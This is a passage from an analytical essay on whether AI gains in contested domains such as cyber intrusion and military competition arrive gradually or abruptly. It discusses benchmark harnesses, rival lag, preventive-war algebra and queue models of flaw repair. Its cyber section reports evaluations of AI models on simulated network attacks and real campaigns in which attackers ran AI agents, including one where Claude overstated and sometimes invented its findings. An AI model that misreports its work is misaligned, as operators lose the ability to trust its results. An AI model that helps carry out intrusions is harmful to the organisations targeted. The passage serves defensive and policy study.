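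*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found larger differences. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models on 139 questions, with three attempts at each, in three harnesses. The first was a simple loop of thinking and acting, the second wrote a full plan before acting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between harnesses, or by 14 if attempts interrupted by a software fault are counted as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 4 to 6 points.

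The simple loop also had different tools from the other two, so we cannot tell from Starace's study how much of the difference came from how each harness organised the work. The study is still some evidence against the idea that harnesses stop mattering as models improve. Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the harness, and the results did not support this. Scores gathered in the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) suggest instead that harnesses matter less as models improve. On SWE-bench Verified, they range from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

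How much a harness improves a model's performance depends on the task. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in the Latch agent. The gains came mainly on tasks with many steps, as would be expected if small improvements at each step compound. METR measured how long a task the same model could complete and found no advantage for Claude Code over METR's own simple loop. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of statistical resamples, which is nearly a tie.

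These results are consistent with each other if a harness helps mainly by supplying something the model needs but lacks, such as a memory of its own reasoning or a way to finish a truncated answer. Once every harness has these parts, switching harnesses would make little difference. The largest jumps would come when somebody first assembles a working system, and later refinements would add much less. But no study has tested this explanation directly, and nearly all the evidence comes from benchmarks without an opponent.

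A harness could also change the outcome of one important contest without raising an agent's average score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that changing the harness can change which tasks an agent solves while leaving its total about the same. Liu and Han looked for the same effect but found no set of tasks on which a given harness reliably did better. Most such differences in their data disappeared or reversed when they repeated the run.

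### All-or-nothing scoring

One could object that these jumps come from how people measure performance. Researchers had reported that some abilities were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones, and called these abilities emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the abruptness could come from the measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that nonlinear or discontinuous measures "produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous ones show smooth and predictable change.

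Adding large numbers is a simple example. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the test accepts only a completely correct one. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time passes about 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, it passes about 60% of the time, though a count of correct digits would show only a modest improvement.

Later work supports this objection only in part. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict text during training. On two collections of multiple-choice questions, performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then began to rise. The same turning point appeared when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right answer, which changes continuously.

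*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The models' results clustered into separate groups, even under a continuous measure of error. So although all-or-nothing scoring explains some apparent jumps, others seem to come from the models themselves.

In a battle-like domain, both sides care about whether the whole task succeeds. An intruder who has completed 31 of the 32 steps needed to reach a company's customer records does not have the records, and the intruder's average performance makes no difference to the company. If reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of completing all 32 steps jumps from 3% to 72%, and that jump is real for both sides.

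Schaeffer and colleagues' point is still useful for forecasting, because a defender who records how far each attempt got can see the change coming while nearly every intrusion still fails. Partial success sometimes has value too, which makes the change less abrupt than the arithmetic suggests. For example, an intruder who fails to reach the customer records may still have stolen some passwords.

### What integration cannot supply

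A harness can combine skills that different components have. A language model that plays chess badly can pass each position to a chess program and play extremely well. But if no component can do a step at all, the system will fail at that step however many times it retries.

The person building the harness often supplies the missing skill, as Meyerson and colleagues did by including the strategy for the puzzle. This works only for problems the person has foreseen. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Opponents have reason to create unfamiliar situations, so a hand-made harness may perform worse in a real contest than in tests.

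A better model can produce a gain that a better harness does not. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games. Astra scored much higher without them, though on a separate, non-public set.

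## How rivals and human workers make the change gradual

The harness experiments measured what a model can do alone. Outside a test, a person can often do the step that the model cannot, and competitors who see a better system at work will try to copy it. Both tend to spread the effects of a jump in AI abilities over time, though neither does so in every kind of contest.

### People fill the gaps

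Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher, made the argument about people in a written debate in late 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They disagreed about what human history suggests. Yudkowsky thinks complicated systems usually contain some thresholds, and that people imagine a smooth future for AI only because they don't yet know the details. Humanity crossed such a threshold with communication or culture, so he expects AI to cross a few strange ones too.

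Ngo replies that AI's impact should have few thresholds, because at every stage people will be doing whatever AI can't. Early humans had no such help. He argues that they would have developed more gradually if they could have learned from the existing culture of another intelligent species.

The simulated 32-step network attack illustrates his point. Suppose an agent is 99% reliable at 31 of the steps and cannot do the remaining one at all. It never finishes alone, but it finishes 73% of the time with a person who always gets that step right. If a later model can also do the missing step with 99% reliability, the agent finishes 72% of the time alone. Its success rate without help has jumped from zero, but an attacker who already had a helper is no more likely to succeed in any one attack. That attacker can, however, launch many more attacks. A helper who spends an hour on each one can support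 about eight a day, while an agent working alone can run as many as its owner can pay for.

Yudkowsky accepts part of Ngo's argument. He expects AI to have little effect on national income until it is powerful enough to bypass the human economy. Before then, he thinks, people will build businesses in which humans do most of the work and AI does one part, take the profits and attempt nothing more ambitious. He also expects them to avoid heavily regulated work such as housebuilding and medicine, where AI might otherwise make a large difference.

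Yudkowsky and Ngo disagree more about how far people can stretch narrow systems. Yudkowsky says that science has many parts and fails if any is missing, which resembles Kremer's O-ring model. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, cannot invent the new concepts that a field like nanotechnology would need. Ngo expects people to find increasingly clever ways around such limits, for example by training a second narrow system to make up for a shortage of simulations. Yudkowsky answers that the second system would lack training data for the same reason as the first. Ngo becomes more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence will bring a sharp change, but he also expects it to take longer to arrive.

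Simple arithmetic suggests that each of them is right about a different stage. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take a person an hour, and software does any automated task almost instantly. Automating the first task raises output per hour of human work by 11%. Automating the ninth doubles it, from five times the original level to ten times. After the tenth, human time no longer limits output. The early gains are small because people still do the remaining tasks, and most of the increase comes from automating the last few.

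### When people are too slow

Ngo's argument holds only if people have time to do their part. Suppose an operation has 100 steps, each of which takes a person ten minutes or an AI system ten seconds, and the opponent will respond effectively after an hour. People working alone would need almost 17 hours. With 90 steps automated, the operation takes 115 minutes, and with 95 it takes 66. With 96 it takes 56 minutes and finishes before the opponent responds. Each automated step saves the same amount of time, but only the 96th changes the result, because until then the steps left to people make the operation too slow.

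There may also be too few people to keep up. A security team that can investigate 50 alerts a day can handle 40, but would leave most of them uninvestigated if it received 400, even if each alert were no harder than before. People may also not be skilled enough to help. The best chess program of 2020 was rated about 700 points above Kasparov's peak rating, so even a player of his strength could have done little to improve its moves.

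Ngo's argument therefore works best for office work, medicine and most of the ordinary economy, where a task can wait until someone is free. It also applies to some contests, such as a lawsuit in which a lawyer has three weeks to answer a claim and can check an AI system's draft and rewrite the weak parts. The argument is weakest where the opponent reacts within minutes or seconds, or where one side can increase its attacks faster than the other can find people to handle them.

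### How long an advantage lasts

Rivals limit the advantage of whoever integrates AI first by copying or countering it. The time they need to do this is the rival lag, and the advantage is worth little unless its owner can use it before the lag ends.

Suppose the rival lag is four months. A group of intruders finds a better way to run its agents and needs three weeks to break into a company and take its data. The group gets the full benefit of the improvement because it finishes more than three months before the company can match its methods, and copying them afterwards does not bring the data back. A retailer with the same lag finds an equally large improvement in how it serves customers, but needs two years to win over all the customers it could attract. If they switch at a steady rate, the retailer has won only a sixth of them when its rival catches up.

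This assumes a single improvement. If the leader keeps improving, a rival that copies everything four months late never catches up. Suppose both sides double their strength every year. The leader is then always about 26% stronger, because four months is a third of a year and the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. Under the ratio form of the contest success function, the leader's chance of winning is 56% at m = 1, 76% at m = 5 and 99% at m = 20, where the contest is highly decisive. The leader has to keep finding improvements to hold this advantage, though, and the lead among AI laboratories has often changed hands.

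### How far behind the copies are

The best-measured lag is between closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can run, and open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares them on an index that combines many benchmarks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills on 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, though Mozilla itself promotes open source. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days that open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved.

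| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for the leading model |

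AISI's range comes from two kinds of test, short tasks and simulated attacks on networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On the 32-step network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

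The institute warns against applying these figures to abilities other than cyber. It also says they do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps of two closed models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Nobody can measure this kind of lag until the follower has caught up, so GLM-5.2 shows how long it took to match the closed models of February, but not how long it would take to match those of April.

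Other tests suggest that open-weight models can be far behind the newest models. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later jointly tested Kimi K3, a better open-weight model. According to The Decoder, it was also far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

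The lag could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, could trail by up to nine months because of tighter limits on renting advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). This estimate is conditional, and Raschka's figure of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not suggest that the lag had widened in this way by early December.

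How well these figures represent the rival lag depends on who the rivals are. For two firms that buy access to the same closed model, the lag is the time each needs to copy the other's harness and working methods, and no comparable series of measurements seems to exist for that time. The open-weight lag matters more when developers refuse to sell a dangerous ability, or sell it only to approved customers. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

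### Having a technology and absorbing it

A rival that has copied a model still has to learn to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz (2010) explains the spread of military innovations by how much money and organisational change they require. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, so few navies have used them well. Suicide bombing is cheap, but Horowitz argues that established armed groups with settled ways of operating, such as the Provisional IRA, found it hard to adopt. Newer groups had less to change. An innovation that costs little but requires a lot of reorganisation can therefore favour newcomers over powerful incumbents.

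Existing AI models are often cheap to use but harder for a large organisation to adopt. At the prices AISI quotes, a long attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Almost any organisation can afford that, but a large one may have to change who approves decisions and who answers for mistakes, and decide which records an agent may read. A small criminal group or a new trading firm has much less to change. In a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz argues that first movers will find it harder to keep their advantage if military AI stays close to commercial AI, because commercial technology spreads quickly.

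Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, makes a similar point in an interview for the OpenAI paper on international security. He says that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how the military assimilates it. He compares an army that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast, because if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring one part of this problem, which is how long computing capacity takes to be ready after a government decides to use it for a national purpose. A country with many scattered data centres might respond more slowly in a crisis than one with less computing that its armed forces can already use.

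Slow absorption of the technology delays the first user and makes the change more gradual, but it can also lengthen that user's lead. If a rival gets an equivalent model after four months and then takes two years to reorganise around it, the real lag is 28 months. The French army was in a similar position with its new armoured divisions in May 1940.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for gradual change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but through people and institutions. They separate progress in AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption. A new model can appear in months, but firms may need decades to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous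 and regulators want evidence. Factories were also slow to reorganize around electricity. Pruet and colleagues note that it was at first a direct substitute for the central source of mechanical power, and they think AI adoption may have lagged behind its potential in a similar way.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse through the model alone, because the model often has no information about how its output will be used. An email that urges the reader to click on a link may be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and where the link leads. They would therefore put most defences elsewhere, for example in email filters and browsers. They also argue that automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to favour defenders, who can use them before attackers do. If that continues, wide access to AI strengthens defence as well as attack.

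Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong where adoption is cumulative, as it is for most uses of AI. It is less convincing for contests that end before institutions can adapt. The claim about software flaws, for instance, depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find before attackers exploit them. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics. Their essay therefore gives little reason to rule out sudden change in the military domain, which most resembles May 1940. It does give a good reason not to infer from a sudden change in one contest that the rest of the economy will change as quickly.

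### Why a trailing state might strike first

Pruet and colleagues describe three ways AI capabilities might improve as a country invests more. In the first, which they illustrate with the normal-technology view, capabilities improve gradually. In the second, capabilities improve abruptly, so a small lead in reaching some threshold could bring a decisive advantage. The third, which they call "spiky AI", falls between these two, with extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cyber security.

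Whether gains are gradual or abrupt affects whether a country that is behind has a reason to attack. The paper describes two hypothetical states. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly equal. The other state expects to stay behind permanently and can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI programme. If gains are gradual, waiting does it some harm, but the harm is bearable and an attack would do it more. If gains are abrupt, waiting may leave it at the leader's mercy, and an early attack can look like the less harmful choice.

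A little algebra makes the comparison clearer. Let q be the chance that the leader gains the feared advantage, D the damage to the trailing state if it does, C the cost of attacking and s the chance that the attack prevents the advantage. Waiting has an expected cost of qD. Attacking costs C plus the damage that may follow anyway, (1 − s)qD. Attacking is therefore cheaper when

C < s · q · D

Suppose the trailing state would lose 30 points by launching an attack, on a scale where total defeat means losing 100. If it is certain to lose 10 points from its rival's gradual progress, attacking is never worthwhile, even if the attack is sure to work. If there is a 50% chance that the rival gains an abrupt advantage that would make it lose 90, attacking is worthwhile when the attack has more than a two-thirds chance of working. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that abrupt gains do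 not automatically justify an attack. Protecting data centres well, or spreading them over many places, lowers an attack's chance of working and may remove the motive.

The motive is also weaker if the trailing state is only a short way behind, because it may catch up before the leader can use its advantage. Pruet and colleagues assume that the trailing state stays behind permanently, which is a strong assumption if copies appear within months. But a constant lag of a few months could still be dangerous in a highly decisive contest, as the 99% figure shows.

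Leaders' beliefs may matter more than the true values. Pruet and colleagues argue that a government is less likely to attack first if it thinks it has time to respond, while uncertainty about an imminent advantage makes preventive war more attractive. They add that outsiders may find it almost impossible to see what AI has discovered inside a small data centre. A trailing state might then overestimate q and attack a rival that was years from any decisive advantage, or underestimate q and do nothing.

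The paper does not analyze the same choice for spiky AI. By the same reasoning, one side's extraordinary ability in one area gives its rival a strong motive to strike first only if that ability could decide a conflict by itself or disable the rival's means of responding.

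## Cyber operations

Breaking into a computer network is one of the clearest candidates for a battle-like domain. A company tries to keep intruders out, an intruder who doesn't reach its customer records usually gains little, and the company may not notice a theft for weeks. An attack by a spy or thief on a chosen target therefore passes all four tests.

For a criminal who will rob any company, however, income grows gradually as the tools improve. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, a thousand attempts produce about 300 victims, and raising the chance to 33% adds about 30 more. Each victim still suffers a sudden loss. Much of the disagreement about AI and cyber security arises because people have different kinds of attacker in mind.

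### The 32-step test

The most informative measurements come from "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack built for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Experts designed a network of about 20 computers in four zones, with weaknesses that an attacker has to exploit in sequence. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to take over all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness showed the model whether it had completed the task but gave it no feedback on partial progress.

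Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* then reported the first complete attacks, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which finished 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 had also completed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it finished 2 of 10 runs, while AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3. The AISI update also reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10.

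The best result therefore went from no complete runs to more than half in about three months. Ten runs are a small sample, though. A model with a 25% chance of finishing would still fail all ten about 6% of the time, and six successes are compatible with a true chance between about 26% and 88%. The improvement is large, but the figures do not establish that the chance of finishing jumped from 10% to 90%.

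### Are all the steps equally hard?

The chained-steps formula offers a way to check these results. Suppose every step has the same chance p of success and the first failure ends the run. The average number of completed steps is then

p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

An average of 16 steps requires p to be about 95.3%, which implies that Opus 4.6 should have finished about 22% of its runs. It finished none, but that would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against the formula. For the first version of Mythos Preview, an average of 22 steps implies 97.6% per step and a 46% chance of finishing. It finished 30% of its runs, a gap that chance could also easily explain.

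Results from AISI's other simulated network are harder to reconcile with the assumption that all steps are equally difficult. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer Mythos Preview finished 60% of its runs on the 32-step network, which implies a 98.4% success rate per step. At that rate it should have finished a 7-step attack about 89% of the time, but it finished only 3 of 10 runs. Its implied failure rate per step was about ten times as high on Cooling Tower as on the 32-step network. Part of this difference may come from how AISI divides an attack into steps, since one step can involve much more work than another.

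A few hard steps may also matter on the 32-step network. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell from this whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of its first ten attempts. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across all ten, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, not far beyond Opus 4.6's overall average. One would expect this if something around the middle of the attack stops many runs and the rest is easier, but seven runs are too few to confirm it.

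How difficulty is spread across the steps of an attack affects how much warning defenders get. If all steps are about equally hard, the average number of steps completed rises well before full attacks become common. If one step blocks the rest, a model can stay at 16 steps for a year and then finish most of its attacks as soon as a human helper or a specialised tool supplies the missing skill.

### Models, budgets and the missing defenders

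The jump in complete runs came mainly from better models, so it is not direct evidence of what integration can do. AISI had already measured rapid progress on shorter hacking tasks. It measures the length of task, in estimated human expert time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. If the failure rate per step fell at the same pace, three months of progress would raise a 22% chance of finishing 32 steps to about 37%. Part of the jump may therefore be ordinary progress that looks sudden because only complete runs count. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also beat the trend on the short tasks, so ordinary progress probably does not explain all of it.

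How a model is run still affects what it can do. AISI caps the short tasks at 2.5 million tokens each to keep results comparable over the years. With this cap, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. Without it, the model always solved the sixth too. McFadyen and colleagues gave models larger budgets, automatic summaries of earlier work and repeated chances to submit an answer. They found newer models tend to gain more from large budgets, which allow them to solve harder tasks. A test with a small budget can therefore miss abilities that an attacker with more money would have.

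An attacker can also try again. If each run has a 30% chance of success, seven independent runs give a 92% chance of at least one success. If each has a 60% chance, three runs give 94%. Seven runs would cost about $600 at the Opus 4.6 price of about $85 a run, although newer models may be more expensive.

However, AISI notes that these networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and that models were not penalised for actions that would set off alerts. It concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended business networks once it has access, but that the results don't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. Even a modest defence could considerably reduce a model's success rate. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step and shutting the intruder out, a model that would otherwise finish 60% of its attacks would finish about 12%, and its failed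 attempts would alert the defenders to the next ones.

### What attackers have done so far

Attacks on real organisations involve defenders and real consequences, but most of the evidence about them comes from companies that sell AI models or security services. These companies see only the attackers they detect, and they can benefit from showing either that the danger is serious or that they have it under control.

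In November 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed case, an espionage campaign that it had detected in September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group connected Claude Code to mostly standard security tools and directed it at about 30 organisations, succeeding against a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, at request rates no human team could match, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

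The campaign was a case of integration, because the group combined an existing model with existing tools. It is weaker evidence of a flip, because the group could probably already break into some of these organisations, and Anthropic had no way to measure how many it would have entered without AI. The clearer gain was in how many targets a few people could attack at once.

Attackers were automating longer pieces of work by the second quarter of 2026. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* describes a case investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. An attacker planned, built and ran a campaign to steal login details in less than six hours and obtained thousands of them, while AI agents dealt with technical problems as they arose. Google also found a server managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets.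 But Help Net Security reports that Google said in September it had not yet seen any attacker run a fully automated operation against a real target.

In August, attackers used AI agents against PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one attacker used hundreds of agents and made the first real break-in in under four hours. The campaign compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. The attacker's position resembles that of the indiscriminate criminal, who can use one successful method against hundreds of victims. A well-prepared organisation could still have protected itself, but it had very little time.

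On 16 November Google reported something closer to a complete automated attack. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes an exposed server that Google had found. Its software continuously examined updates to other programs to find the flaws they fixed, then attacked systems that had not yet installed the updates. No person intervened between finding a flaw and using it. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) adds that a note on the server called the work a pilot.

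The November finding covers the discovery and exploitation of a flaw, which is only part of an intrusion, so it does not necessarily reverse Google's September statement. The server held programs for later stages and data from victims, but it is unclear how often the automated system succeeded or how much of that data it obtained. Google found the system because the operator had left the server exposed. More careful operators may have built similar systems earlier without anyone noticing, so the date of the first observation is weak evidence of when the first attack occurred.

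On 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals had been using ARTEX, an open-source system of AI agents for testing security, in real attacks since at least August. Their targets included financial, government and technology organisations around the world. According to the FBI, the tool greatly shortens the time needed to combine attack techniques and allows people with minimal technical expertise to attack several targets at once. ARTEX is a harness that anyone can copy, so it will not give one attacker an advantage over others for long, but it may give all of them an advantage over their victims.

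Google regards the cost of access to powerful models as one of the main barriers for attackers. Some avoid it by breaking into other people's cloud accounts. ETV Bharat reports that fraudulent charges in some cases passed $100,000 in a day, and that underground shops resell access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those prices, a run as long as AISI's would cost $10 to $2,500.

The tools have clear weaknesses. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that help defenders detect them, and many of the attack programs that AI writes do not work. The tools exploit relatively simple flaws, and most attackers still rely on stolen passwords and outdated software. These limits are consistent with AISI's caution about well-defended networks. Researchers expect the tools to become harder to detect as models improve.

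Attackers exploited an average of eight "zero-day" flaws (flaws for which no fix yet exists) per month in 2025 and 11 per month in 2026, with 22 in August. One unusual month is weak evidence of a new trend, and better detection could explain some of the increase. The totals also don't show how many of the attacks used AI.

### When people find flaws faster than they can fix them

Attackers and defenders search for flaws in the same software. If defenders find a flaw first and repair it, attackers lose the chance to exploit it. Finding more flaws therefore seems to favour defenders, but only if they can keep up with the repairs.

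Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats repair as a queue. Let a be the number of real, exploitable flaws that people find in a month, μ the greatest number the repair team can fix in a month, and B the backlog. The backlog changes at the rate

dB/dt = a − min(B, μ)

If flaws keep arriving faster than they can be fixed (a > μ), the backlog grows without limit. Suppose a team can fix 50 flaws a month and currently receives 20. It can keep up as long as AI multiplies discovery by no more than 2.5. If AI triples discovery, 60 flaws arrive each month and the backlog grows by 10 a month for as long as this continues. A small increase in discovery, from 2.4 to 2.6 times the old rate, is enough to turn a stable backlog into one that keeps growing.

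Faghani's model, however, limits discovery to a stock of undiscovered flaws, which new code refills. Suppose the same team inherits software with 1,200 undiscovered flaws, and new releases add 20 a month. If AI finds all the old flaws within a year, along with each new one, the team receives 120 a month and its backlog reaches 840. After that it receives only 20 a month and clears the backlog in another 28 months. In this example, faster discovery brings a dangerous period of a little over three years, followed by safer software. The backlog grows forever only if programmers keep adding flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

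A large backlog also makes it harder to choose what to fix first. Faghani assumes that these choices get worse once reports exceed the number that staff can assess, so dangerous flaws may wait behind trivial ones. A similar problem arose in October 2026, when hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared online after the release of fixes for two flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. ETV Bharat reports that experts had to check each one. None worked, but they used up defenders' time.

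Faghani also simulated a network of 260 connected systems in which AI had made discovery eight times as fast. An index of attackers' control of the network, weighted by importance, ended at 0.66 when he doubled repair capacity, 0.83 when he instead weakened the links between systems by 60%, and 0.62 when he did both. The paper's summary suggests that separating systems can help more than faster repair in networks with a few central hubs, but faster repair helped more in this simulation, which used such a network. All the simulation's inputs are assumptions, so the general argument is more useful than the estimates.

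### If AI helps both sides equally

In the model by Cosandal and colleagues, the balance between attackers and defenders changes even if both improve equally. Each attacker who exploits a flaw draws in others, until defenders find and repair it. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows at a rate below both the rate at which defenders find each flaw and their spare capacity for repair. The paper gives an example in which AI doubles both sides' abilities.

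| Rate in the example | Before AI | After both sides double |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery by defenders | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare repair capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average attacks per flaw | 34 | Unlimited |

The average is unlimited because a few flaws stay undiscovered for so long that the attacks on them dominate it, not because every flaw attracts endless attacks. If attackers gradually lost interest in old flaws, as in the paper's alternative model, the average would be finite.

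The result also depends a lot on what AI speeds up. The number of attackers grows at the rate at which each attracts others (0.40 before AI) minus the rate at which each completes an attack and leaves (0.25). In the example, AI doubles only the first rate, so growth rises from 0.15 to 0.55. This seems an odd choice, since faster attacks are one of the main things attackers have gained from AI. If the second rate doubles too, growth rises only to 0.30, and by the paper's formula the average is about 7 attacks per flaw instead of 34. The example therefore shows that equal improvement can be dangerous, but gives no reason to think it usually will be.

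### When an attacker gives up

Defenders do not have to stop every attack if they can make attacking unprofitable. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) derives a simple condition for this. The model is about defending AI systems against manipulation, but its structure also fits a company defending a network.

The attacker and the defender race to find the same flaw. Let F be the rate at which the defender finds it and R the rate at which the defender repairs the damage after a break-in. The attacker gains v for each day of access, pays c for each unit of effort and finds flaws at a rate s per unit of effort. With effort e, the attacker wins the race with probability

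se / (se + F)

This is the ratio form of the contest success function with a decisiveness of 1. The first small unit of effort adds about s/F to the chance of winning, and a win is worth v/R because access lasts 1/R days on average. That effort is therefore worth vs/(FR), and later units are worth less. The attacker gives up when even the first unit costs more than it brings in, which happens when

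F · R ≥ vs / c

The defender can reach this threshold through faster discovery, faster repair or both. Suppose vs/c is 4 and both defensive rates are 1. At the attacker's best level of effort, the chance of a break-in is 50%. Doubling F lowers that chance to about 29%, and doubling both rates lowers it to zero. The chance falls steadily as the defender approaches the threshold, so attacks don't suddenly collapse when the defender reaches it.

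Equal progress is much better for the defender in this model. If F, R and s all double, the left side of the condition quadruples while the right side doubles, so the chance of a break-in falls from 50% to about 29%. The defender benefits from both finding flaws sooner and ending break-ins sooner. But AI might also reduce the attacker's cost, c, and if c halves as well, the chance stays at 50%. In practice, the outcome depends on whether AI lowers the attacker's cost faster than it speeds up discovery and repair.

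Majumdar and Chavan chose their values for v, s, c and the defensive rates as illustrations, and nobody seems to have measured them for a typical company. The model also assumes that the attacker can observe the defences before choosing how hard to try. It fits criminals who weigh costs against profits better than it fits spies under orders, because a government that values access to a rival's network very highly may never give up. The defender may then reasonably decide that complete deterrence costs more than the break-ins it would prevent.

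### How quickly defenders repair

Organisations have been slow to repair software flaws. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they took about 55 days to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to exploit, counting from the day a fix was available. Mass exploitation of such flaws typically began after five days. The 2025 report found that organisations had fully repaired only 54% of the flaws in devices on the edge of their networks, such as those that let staff connect from home, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

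Faster attacks make less difference to organisations that repair flaws slowly than to those that repair them quickly. If repairs proceeded at a steady pace over those 55 days, about 95% of the flaws would still be open after five days and nearly all of them after four hours, so attackers already had plenty of time. An organisation that always repairs flaws within a day used to finish well before mass exploitation began, but it may be too late against an attack like the one on PaperCut, which succeeded in less than four hours. AI could therefore cause the most abrupt change for organisations that repair quickly.

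AI can shorten parts of the repair process. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. AISI reports that when it used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own computer systems, every model found something worth fixing.

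But once a repair is written, someone has to check that it does not break anything else, and then thousands of organisations have to install it. A hospital may have to wait until it can safely take a machine out of use. In Faghani's terms, AI has increased a and may have sped up one stage of μ, but the slowest stage still limits the overall rate. The server that Google found shows that publishing a fix can also help attackers locate the flaw, so releasing the fix may leave an organisation worse off until it installs it.

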